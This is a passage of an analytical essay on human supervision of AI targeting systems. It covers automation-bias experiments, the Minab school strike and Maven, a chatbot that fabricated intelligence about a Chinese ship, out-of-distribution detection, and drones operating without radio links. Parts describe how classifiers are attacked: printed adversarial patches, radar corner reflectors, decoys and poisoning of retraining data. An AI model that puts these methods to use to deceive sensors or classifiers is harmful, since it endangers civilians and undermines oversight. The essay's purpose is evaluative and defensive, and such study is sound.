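More recent evidence points the same way but is weaker. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, again found that cues made searches faster. It also reported a trend towards missing an uncued, less expected, high-priority target, though "trend" usually means that the result might be due to chance. People also followed wrong cues blindly, which is automation bias rather than a failure to see what was unusual. *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness* (Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, goes further than the cueing studies. It found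 that people overlooked a conspicuous object, even though they were looking for it, because the setting was unexpected.

### Students, screeners and soldiers

Defenders of supervision can fairly reply that most participants in these experiments were students, online workers or players of a phone game. A drone operator who has watched the same twenty kilometres of road for a year knows that the farmer at the crossroads keeps a crane in his yard. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, this local knowledge is specific and decisive, and the classifier doesn't have it. None of these experiments gave participants knowledge of this kind.

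There is some evidence that training and experience help. Tai and colleagues cite a comparison in which certified baggage screeners did better at the task than undergraduates and felt less time pressure and fatigue. They also cite several studies in which experts missed fewer rare targets after researchers made the targets appear more often, so practice can partly reset a professional's expectations. In the 1998 experiment, the Army participants remembered the positions of targets more accurately and with more confidence than the civilians. People also differ in how well they find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, so an army could test candidates and choose the best.

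The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. The same paper gives miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. These are the worst figures, not typical ones, but they come from people doing their own jobs. Tai and colleagues add that recent work suggests people need more exposure to adjust to a new frequency than researchers had thought, whatever their expertise. Half of the participants in the nuclear device experiment had military training, but their reported advantage was in remembering positions, not in noticing the device. There were only eight of these soldiers, six from a university officer training programme, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. The best evidence that people see too many exceptions comes from clinicians, who knew their patients and their field.

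Local knowledge can lead operators to make exceptions they shouldn't. An operator who knows about the farmer's crane may dismiss a launcher parked beside it, and an enemy who has watched the same road may park the launcher there for that reason. Operators are also more likely to learn which of their hunches to trust if they find out when they were wrong. A Ukrainian pilot who flies over the wreck the next morning finds out within a day. A supervisor in another country who approves a strike and goes on to the next one may never learn what it hit.

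If experienced operators recognised 80 per cent of unusual cases and wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of routine ones, and the other figures in the worked example stayed the same, selective review would be worthwhile once about 1 case in 300 was unusual. If they recognised 30 per cent and wrongly flagged 15 per cent, about 1 case in 16 would have to be unusual. No published trial seems to have measured these two rates for soldiers supervising a target classifier, although such a trial would not be difficult. An army could mix 200 pictures known to be unfamiliar to the classifier into 1,000 routine ones and ask operators to mark only those they would want to examine. This would measure a recognition rate of 80 per cent to within about 6 percentage points, and a false-flag rate of 2 per cent to within about 1.

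## Whether supervisors still check once the machine has given an answer

An operator who can pick out unusual pictures in a trial still has to do so on shift, with the classifier's answer already on the screen. Automation bias, the tendency to accept that answer, can stop the operator from looking properly. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong answer, as when a supervisor approves an attack on a tractor labelled "tank". In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, as when a supervisor stops scanning the raw video and misses a line of striped trucks that the classifier didn't flag.

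### How a separate check turns into a copy

Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 images in 100, and a person who saw the same images without its labels would get nine of those ten right. Their errors overlap little, so the person should make an excellent supervisor. On shift, however, the person sees the label first and, two times in three, looks at the picture only long enough to confirm that something is there. They now catch three of the errors instead of nine. An army that tested the person and the classifier separately would not predict this drop, because the extra shared errors appear only when the two work together.

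Deferring to the classifier can reduce errors, because it also keeps a supervisor from overturning correct answers. In the earlier example, a supervisor caught 60 per cent of the classifier's errors and wrongly overrode 2 per cent of its correct answers. If that supervisor accepts half of all labels without looking, both figures halve. On familiar ground, where the classifier errs in 2 per cent of cases, the combined error rate falls from 2.8 to 2.4 per cent. In the snow, where it errs in 40 per cent, the combined rate rises from 17.2 to 28.6 per cent. Over months on familiar ground, supervisors can therefore learn that agreeing reduces errors, a habit that becomes harmful when conditions change.

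Supervisors probably check less when the classifier is very good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more errors from over-relying on automation when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to advice about a military target. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They could go by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and parts of the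 aircraft hidden.

In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but this understates how often they switched when the advice contradicted them. The advice was random and right half the time, so it would have agreed with a person's first answer in about half of the rounds. If people hardly ever changed an answer the adviser had just confirmed, they switched in about 46 per cent of the rounds where it disagreed with them.

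Changing an answer on an AI's advice could be reasonable. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, against 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers on an AI's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every round wrong. Participants also did so about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where less of the aircraft was visible.

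Human advisers also had this effect. People changed their answers most often for a human analyst when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and training, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still being tested. So some apparent automation bias is a general willingness to take advice.

Horowitz and Kahn focused on what people knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience changed their answers on an AI's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. A one-day course on AI might therefore make an army's supervisors more trusting of it, though the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone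 through a course.

The experiment had people commit to an answer before they heard the advice, then reminded them of that answer. Green considers this one of the more promising ways to protect independent judgment. The same people might defer to the machine more often in a targeting cell, because a supervisor who first sees a vehicle already boxed and labeled never forms their own answer.

### West Point cadets on the same task

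In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of the rounds with advice, and the civilians did so in 23 per cent.

The researchers separately analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers estimated the rate at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

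Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the advice was equally unreliable whether or not the adviser was described as tested. A classifier tested extensively in the desert would still be described that way when used in snow, where those tests may not predict its accuracy.

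The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that people wrongly distrust AI more often than they wrongly trust it. The published counts cast doubt on this. The 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians are about what one would expect if the researchers included every easier round with AI advice. In many of those rounds, the participant would already have answered correctly and the AI would have agreed, so keeping the answer would not be a rejection. If the advice was right in about half of the trials, rejecting correct advice in 45 per cent of all trials would mean that people refused about nine in ten correct suggestions. That is hard to believe of the cadets, who scored 77 per cent in practice and seldom had a mistake to correct.

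Whether West Point's training made the cadets harder to mislead is also unclear. The academy teaches cadets about AI, and they were more doubtful than the civilians that AI is more accurate than people. But they were also much better at the task itself (the civilians scored only 52 per cent in practice), and they took the survey three years later, when chatbots had become familiar. The typical cadet finished in 12 minutes and the advice was wrong half the time, so participants had no chance to get used to a machine that is nearly always right. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission.

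### Patriot, Aegis and the easy answer

In the survey, participants who did nothing kept their own answer, whereas the crews of American Patriot batteries in 2003 worked with the opposite default. Horowitz and Kahn, drawing partly on the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, describe the two Patriot shootdowns that killed three people as a cascade of simultaneous human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started the cascade, and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to it. Disagreeing with the machine presumably meant departing from normal practice and took more effort than agreeing.

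An American naval crew made the opposite mistake, a false override, in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis combat system tracks aircraft and helps to direct missiles against them. According to Kahn and colleagues, who cite a 2024 report from Georgetown University's CSET, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment.

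Training crews simply to distrust their systems might have saved the airmen in 2003, but it would not have helped the passengers in 1988. Crews need to know how reliable their system is in the conditions they face, and a procedure that makes disagreeing with the system about as easy as agreeing.

Commanders write those procedures, so some errors that look like automation bias result from policy. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing orders tell people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who issued them are at fault. They apply this to Lavender, the Israeli system whose output soldiers reportedly rubber-stamped. Citing a 2024 Washington Post article, they say that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender probably reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, a stricter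 threshold would have made more difference than a more sceptical operator.

### The report about a Chinese ship

A chatbot's answer may be harder to doubt than a classifier's label because it comes in fluent prose with reasons. According to Defense One, researchers at Wharton business school found in January 2026 that people using chatbots spend less and less time checking the answers and rely on them even when they know the answers are wrong, a pattern the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

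*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, describes a false intelligence report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran that spring. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The article relies on unnamed sources, four of whom described the episode.

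The Indian Express gives the fullest account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that included details of the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public material with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report and sent it out. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. They halted the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

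Nobody has disclosed what the ship was carrying, according to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says there is no information on what checks the report went through before it spread, or on whether the analyst knew the chatbot's interpretation was wrong. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with catching the error, while other accounts mention only officials. None of these accounts explains what prompted the closer look. The Pentagon has not commented.

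The analyst was in effect the chatbot's supervisor, and that check failed. The Maritime Executive describes the report as formatted like any other, so commanders may well have thought they were trusting a colleague's analysis. Automation bias can't explain the behaviour of people who don't know that a machine is involved. A visible chatbot transcript would have given everyone else a reason for doubt, but the analyst removed it by using AI to write up the finding.

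People caught the mistake, as defenders of supervision would expect. But one source told CNN that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, and nobody has published how many of them officials caught in time, so we can't infer from this case how often supervisors catch such errors. Even if the officials had not looked again, the boarding party would have discovered the mistake when it opened the hold, though only after a confrontation with China. With a missile, there would be no such inspection to reveal the mistake before impact.

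### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry have anonymously described its findings to reporters. The Los Angeles Times carried their account in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*.

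Counts of the dead differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, and a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, without presenting this as a final count. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) reports that the general prosecutor in Minab announced a toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician.

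The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American records still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that builders had separated it from the base with walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. These images are the most reliable part of this account because they don't depend on unnamed officials.

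One American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, from which planners draw information about targets. The analyst had supplied what supervisors are supposed to supply seven years before the strike, but the people who approved the strike never received it.

The old entry then went into Maven Smart System with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's armed forces before Tehran could respond, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven did in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken staff hours in past conflicts. The New Indian Express, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that negotiations collapsed shortly before the war, which left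 only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets.

The school's wrong label was an out-of-date record that people had made. No published account blames an image classifier, and Maven's weaknesses in recognising objects in snow or jungle had no known part in the mistake. The automation bias that officials describe was an error of omission. They told reporters that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why staff expected this.

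A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told reporters that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir has since added a function to Maven for re-examining the intelligence behind a target.

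A hypothetical example shows why that misunderstanding could be dangerous. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If the software flags eight of them, an unflagged record has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being out of date, and a hurried planner might reasonably move on. If the software doesn't check whether records are out of date, the planner still sees a record with no warning, but the chance is 1 per cent and all ten outdated records go forward.

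People did review the target after that. The usual steps involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in the military label stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express. If six reviewers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing a stale record, about 1 in 64 stale records would get past all of them. If all six rely on the same database entry, the later reviewers add almost nothing to the first. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

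The Pentagon had also shrunk the teams that mapped the civilian surroundings of targets and proposed safer options, which it had built up after the 2021 strike in Kabul that killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine others. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised questions about the school.

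Some people reject the emphasis on AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports this view, since planners made much the same mistake without any AI. Software may still have contributed by letting staff prepare so many targets so quickly, and by giving them something to rely on instead of checking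 the targets again.

The full inquiry might show how much each factor mattered, but the Pentagon had not published it by late October 2026. Officials say it has been nearly complete for several months. Advisers to Hegseth have told staff that it will not come out before the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report. Until it does, the account of what staff expected from Maven rests on unnamed officials who said they were limited in what they could share.

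### Why officials caught one error and not the other

Time is the most obvious difference. The officials preparing to board the ship had one target, a merchant vessel that would take days to get far. The planners of the Iran campaign had more than 1,000 targets and a deadline. But a shortage of time probably doesn't explain Minab by itself. At the ten minutes per check assumed earlier, seven analysts could look at a recent satellite image of each of 1,000 sites in three eight-hour days. Some sites would need longer, and the analysts had other work, but an organisation the size of Central Command could have done the checks.

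The people who stopped the boarding could also check the chatbot's conclusion against the intelligence it had drawn on, so they did not have to decide whether a nuclear shipment sounded plausible. The reviewers of the Minab target apparently worked from an entry that called the site a military facility. The satellite archive and the 2019 remarks contained evidence against that entry, but as far as anyone has reported, nobody showed it to them.

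It is harder to say how much it mattered to have someone whose job was to doubt. At Minab, the people who came closest to having that job were absent. In the ship case, no account mentions such a person. The officials may have looked again because boarding a Chinese ship was obviously risky, whereas the school was one of a thousand similar entries. People are also more likely to question a new report than a label that has been in a database for years.

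Doubt without evidence can be as dangerous as trust, as the *Vincennes* crew showed, but a reviewer who has evidence can prevent mistakes with little disruption. If a reviewer with recent images rejected nine of the ten stale records in the invented example and wrongly held up 3 per cent of the 990 valid ones, the army would avoid nine mistaken strikes and delay about 30 correct ones. A mobile missile launcher might escape during the delay, but a naval headquarters will usually still be there the next day. Its staff may have left, however, and planners who want to strike everything at once will see the delay as a serious drawback.

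## Getting the same robustness without a person at the moment of firing

A reviewer with recent images could have caught the mistake at Minab, but a program that compared the old record with the same images might have caught it too. A supervisor's value therefore depends on what else an army could do. Engineers can design a classifier to give no answer when an image looks unfamiliar, cross-check different kinds of sensor, and train software on the tricks they expect. An army can also have people look for failures between attacks.

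### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

A classifier that abstains needs a familiarity score and a threshold below which it gives no label. The confidence score is a poor choice because it only compares the categories with one another. The highest raw score can work better. In the earlier softmax example, it was 6 for the familiar image and −4 for the unfamiliar one.

Another approach measures distance. Before its last step, a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Engineers record the average features of each category in the training data and measure how far a new image lies from the nearest average, relative to the usual spread. A common version is the Mahalanobis distance:

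D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new image's features, μ the category's average and Σ a table of how the features vary together.

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently. For tanks in the training data, length divided by width averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the engine averages 50 degrees warmer than the ground, with a standard deviation of 5. If both features follow a bell curve, 95 per cent of tanks have a D² below 6. A crane lorry with a ratio of 3 and an engine of average warmth scores 25, so the classifier abstains. A decoy with a ratio of 2.1 and a heater 52 degrees warmer than the ground scores 0.41, so it looks more typical than most real tanks.

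Real classifiers learn hundreds of features, but only to tell their own categories apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this makes both kinds of score unreliable. A model trained only to separate trucks from cars may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate them. The researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and the distance score told dogs from familiar images barely better than chance. Similarly, a classifier trained on tanks and trucks need not learn what distinguishes plywood from steel.

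### What the proofs rule out

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether more training data would eventually solve the problem. They call detection learnable if an algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable as its training data grow, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that it is not learnable in several situations.

The difficulty is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose some decoys produce exactly the same picture as a tank. The better answer to that picture is "tank" if decoys are rare and "don't know" if they are common. The training data contain only real tanks, so they don't show how common decoys are. An algorithm that learns from them must give the same answer in both cases, and that answer will be wrong in one of them.

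Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirmed this under a looser definition of learning, but showed that detection becomes possible if a minimum gap separates the two. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a longer version of the earlier paper, likewise found that software can learn to detect images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

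There is probably such a gap between a combine harvester and the tanks a classifier was trained on, but decoys are designed to close it. The proofs cover software that sees no unfamiliar examples in training, so they don't rule out that training on captured decoys would help.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually set the threshold so that the classifier accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. In *SAM3-O2D2* (2026), that figure was only 6.6 per cent on one standard test of everyday objects. When a detector labels something a potted plant, the method has a second model, SAM 3, search the picture for potted plants. If SAM 3 finds none at that spot, the method treats the object as unfamiliar. This is a sensible check against mistaking a tractor for a tank, but it would help less against a good decoy, which the second model would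 probably also identify as a tank.

Detection methods do much worse on harder images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 pictures from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, that showed something outside its 1,000 categories. One was a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Every combination of classifier and detection method tested failed to flag at least 51 per cent of these pictures.

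The same pictures are hard for people. Human checkers approved them with the wrong label when researchers built ImageNet. Annotators later marked 474 of ImageNet's pictures as belonging to none of the 1,000 categories. When Rozumnyi and colleagues had people re-examine those pictures with help from software and image searches, the reviewers confirmed that 205 belonged to no category, found an object from one of the categories in 197, and were left unsure about 72. A supervisor has far fewer categories to remember, but may have only seconds to decide.

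A method for detecting unfamiliar images may work in one setting and fail in the next. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods on 17 image collections, and every method accepted more than 80 per cent of unfamiliar images as familiar on at least one. On satellite pictures, a score that compared the categories with one another did little better than chance, while the highest raw score was more useful. Rating each image's familiarity by the lowest of several scores cut the average share wrongly accepted by one method from 42.6 to 30.5 per cent. Even with that improvement, an army that moves to a new theatre would have to test its method again.

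According to *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), familiarity tests also struggle to spot images that an attacker has altered to fool the classifier, and detecting them is almost as hard as labelling them correctly.

### After the classifier declines

Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 objects, 100 of them unfamiliar, and accepts 95 per cent of the familiar ones. It declines 45 familiar objects. If it performs as well as the best combination did on the ImageNet pictures, it declines 49 unfamiliar objects and labels the other 51. At the rate in *SAM3-O2D2*, it declines 93 unfamiliar objects and labels 7.

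The weapon can then hold fire, look again from another angle, or pass the object to a person. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on software agents in business, argues that the share of cases a system hands over doesn't show whether the system is acceptable, because that depends on what happens to those cases next. A supervisor who judges 90 per cent of the 94 declined objects correctly leaves about 9 errors among them, while one who judges 60 per cent correctly leaves about 38.

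The mix of cases can affect the supervisor's accuracy. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found in a user study that people were less accurate on whichever category made up most of their cases. They were also more likely to wrongly switch answers after a long run of identical ones, although this result was exploratory. For example, a supervisor who has just rejected nine decoys may feel that the tenth must be real.

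People can also misinterpret a withheld prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) describes an experiment with clinicians in which the AI could withhold 28 of its 135 predictions about lung and heart disease. Only about 10 per cent of those 28 were correct. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by checking which were wrong, which a real system can't do. In a targeting cell, an operator might assume that the software had judged an unlabelled vehicle harmless.

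### Matching shape, heat and radar together

Paint that fools a camera does not affect radar. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes a scenario in which American forces search for a valuable enemy vehicle using cameras, intercepted communications and synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path. A printed patch might hide the vehicle from the camera, but it would not affect the radar image or the intercepts. To fool all three, the enemy would have to deceive them at the same place and time.

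The gain depends on how the software combines the sensors' outputs. Suppose a decoy has an independent 30 per cent chance of fooling each of three sensors, and each sensor recognises a real target 90 per cent of the time.

| Rule for attacking | Decoys attacked | Real targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 30% | 90% |
| Two of three agree | 21.6% | 97.2% |
| All three agree | 2.7% | 72.9% |

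Requiring all three sensors to agree cuts mistaken attacks by a factor of eleven but misses more than a quarter of the real targets. These figures assume that the sensors err independently, which is generous. The objects that American crews mistook for Scud launchers resembled launchers on both infrared and radar. If a decoy maker adds a convincing heater and reflector, the sensors will be wrong together and the extra ones won't help.

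Zhang and colleagues also warn against simple voting, using the case of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had a laser scanner, a radar and a camera, and two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The researchers recommend software that keeps a continuous record of each object even when its label changes.

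The car also had a human operator, who did not prevent the crash. Adding a person to a system with three sensors does not guarantee robustness either if that person has stopped watching.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own classifier while they train it. For each image x with correct label y, software searches for the small change δ that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the classifier's settings θ to reduce the error on the altered image. In symbols, it looks for the θ that minimises the average of

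max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y)

where ε is the largest change allowed. The result is a classifier that resists changes of about that size and kind. It may still fail against a pattern that covers fewer pixels but changes them more, or against a cardboard box.

The RAND researchers tried a simpler form of this on simulated radar images. They added the bright echo of a corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that sends radar waves straight back, to the middle of each vehicle. The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 per cent, then rose to 56 per cent after they retrained it on images with reflectors. They did not test how an enemy might respond to the retraining, for example by using larger reflectors, which they expect could hide a vehicle completely.

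Some attacks fail even against software that has had no special training. The same team printed patches designed to stop detectors from finding a Jeep. The patches cut detection to nearly zero when pasted onto images digitally, but on the real Jeep, filmed from a drone, they stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers also calculate that, at 30 frames a second, even an attack that works on 99 per cent of video frames would let the software identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. That assumes the software's errors are independent from frame to frame, but frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so the errors would probably come in long runs.

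Other defences have drawbacks. When the team scrambled the pixels of each image in a secret way to hinder attackers, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 20 per cent.

DARPA has funded work on both defending and attacking classifiers. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) produced open software for measuring how well defences hold up. SABER, which followed, aims to build teams that attack military AI systems as an enemy would in the field. Both can reveal weaknesses before a war, but this does not show how a hardened classifier compares with an ordinary one plus a supervisor. An army would need that comparison before removing the supervisor.

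### Noticing that a trick has worked

Training on attacks works only against tricks that engineers have thought of or seen, so somebody has to notice the new ones. Zhang and colleagues point to the Second World War, when each side kept inventing ways to defeat the other's radios and radars, and success depended on how quickly a side recognised that the enemy had beaten a device, withdrew it and issued a replacement.

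For classifiers, developing a fix takes days to weeks, and sending out a software update takes hours. Recognising the problem can take any length of time, because it depends on luck, on how often staff make spot checks, and on statistical warnings. Tricks that hide a vehicle are the hardest to notice, since nothing appears on the screen. The study covered only hiding and left decoys for later work.

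Maurin, who sells decoys, makes the related argument that a false signature may exploit a "window of first exposure" that closes once engineers train the system on confirmed examples. He adds that even a decoy the software rejects may first use up analysts' attention or computing time. He offers this as a proposal, not an observed result, but a closing window would fit the radar experiment and the retraining of Maven in 2022.

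Suppose the enemy introduces a new decoy every 30 days, staff take 10 days to notice it, and engineers take another 5 to collect images, retrain the classifier and distribute the update. The classifier is then vulnerable half the time. Halving the engineers' time would reduce that to 42 per cent, while halving the time to notice would reduce it to 33 per cent.

Staff can notice a new decoy sooner mostly by checking more of the classifier's identifications. If the decoy accounts for 1 in 200 identifications and staff investigate 20 at random each day, they will find one after about ten days on average. If they investigate 40, it takes about five. They have advantages over a supervisor at the moment of firing, because they can compare pictures from different days, ask troops nearby or send a drone to look at the wreck, and a wrong answer wastes time rather than killing someone. But they can't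 prevent mistaken attacks that happen before they notice the problem.

Fast retraining also gives the enemy a chance to mislead the classifier. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher at an Islamabad think tank, warns that an enemy could manipulate the battlefield data from which an adaptive weapon learns. For instance, if soldiers parked real launchers where the other side expected decoys, hurried labellers might mark them as decoys and teach the classifier to ignore launchers. Areej adds that certification means less once a weapon keeps changing after its tests. An army that updates a classifier overnight therefore needs people to check the new training data and test the new version, which lengthens the window again.

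### Changes to target review after Minab

The United States has responded to the Minab strike by adding more software checks and human review before attacks. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (September 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven Smart System. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more open-source information about civilian activity and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

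Such flags could make human review much more practical. In the earlier example, the software flagged 8 of the 10 outdated records in a list of 1,000. If it also flags 5 per cent of the valid ones, analysts have about 58 records to examine. At ten minutes each, they would need less than ten hours, instead of 167 for the whole list. The army would still have to spot-check the rest, because the software missed two outdated records.

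The article gives no figures for how many errors the new checks catch. It also reports that Maven can't correct the military's master databases by itself, so an old entry that the software has flagged can remain until a person changes it. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could lead to another deadly strike.

### When nobody can be reached

None of this requires a radio link during the attack, which matters because jamming can cut a supervisor off from a weapon. Two events in 2026 may show drones attacking without a radio link, though Homeland Security Newswire describes both only briefly.

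On 10 June, a report claimed that Ukrainian forces had used ten "Terminator" drones that found and attacked targets by themselves after losing their communications link, killing Russian soldiers. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer with an interest in showing that the technology works. The report includes no independent confirmation and no figure for how many objects the drones misidentified.

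In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The wreckage contained cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Unless the explosion destroyed an antenna, the lack of one is fairly good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. It is weaker evidence that software chose the target, because the drone could have used a camera and the chip to follow terrain to coordinates that a person entered before launch. In that case, the civilians could have died without a classifier misidentifying them.

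Without a radio link, a drone can't pass doubtful cases to a person, so it has to attack or hold fire. For a drone hunting supply trucks, holding fire is usually the better rule, since missing a truck does much less harm than attacking a bus. In the example of 1,000 objects, a drone following this rule would leave alone 45 familiar objects, many of them real targets, and avoid mistakes on at most about half of the hard unfamiliar ones. A supervisor could identify some of those targets, but the army may decide they aren't worth a vulnerable radio link.

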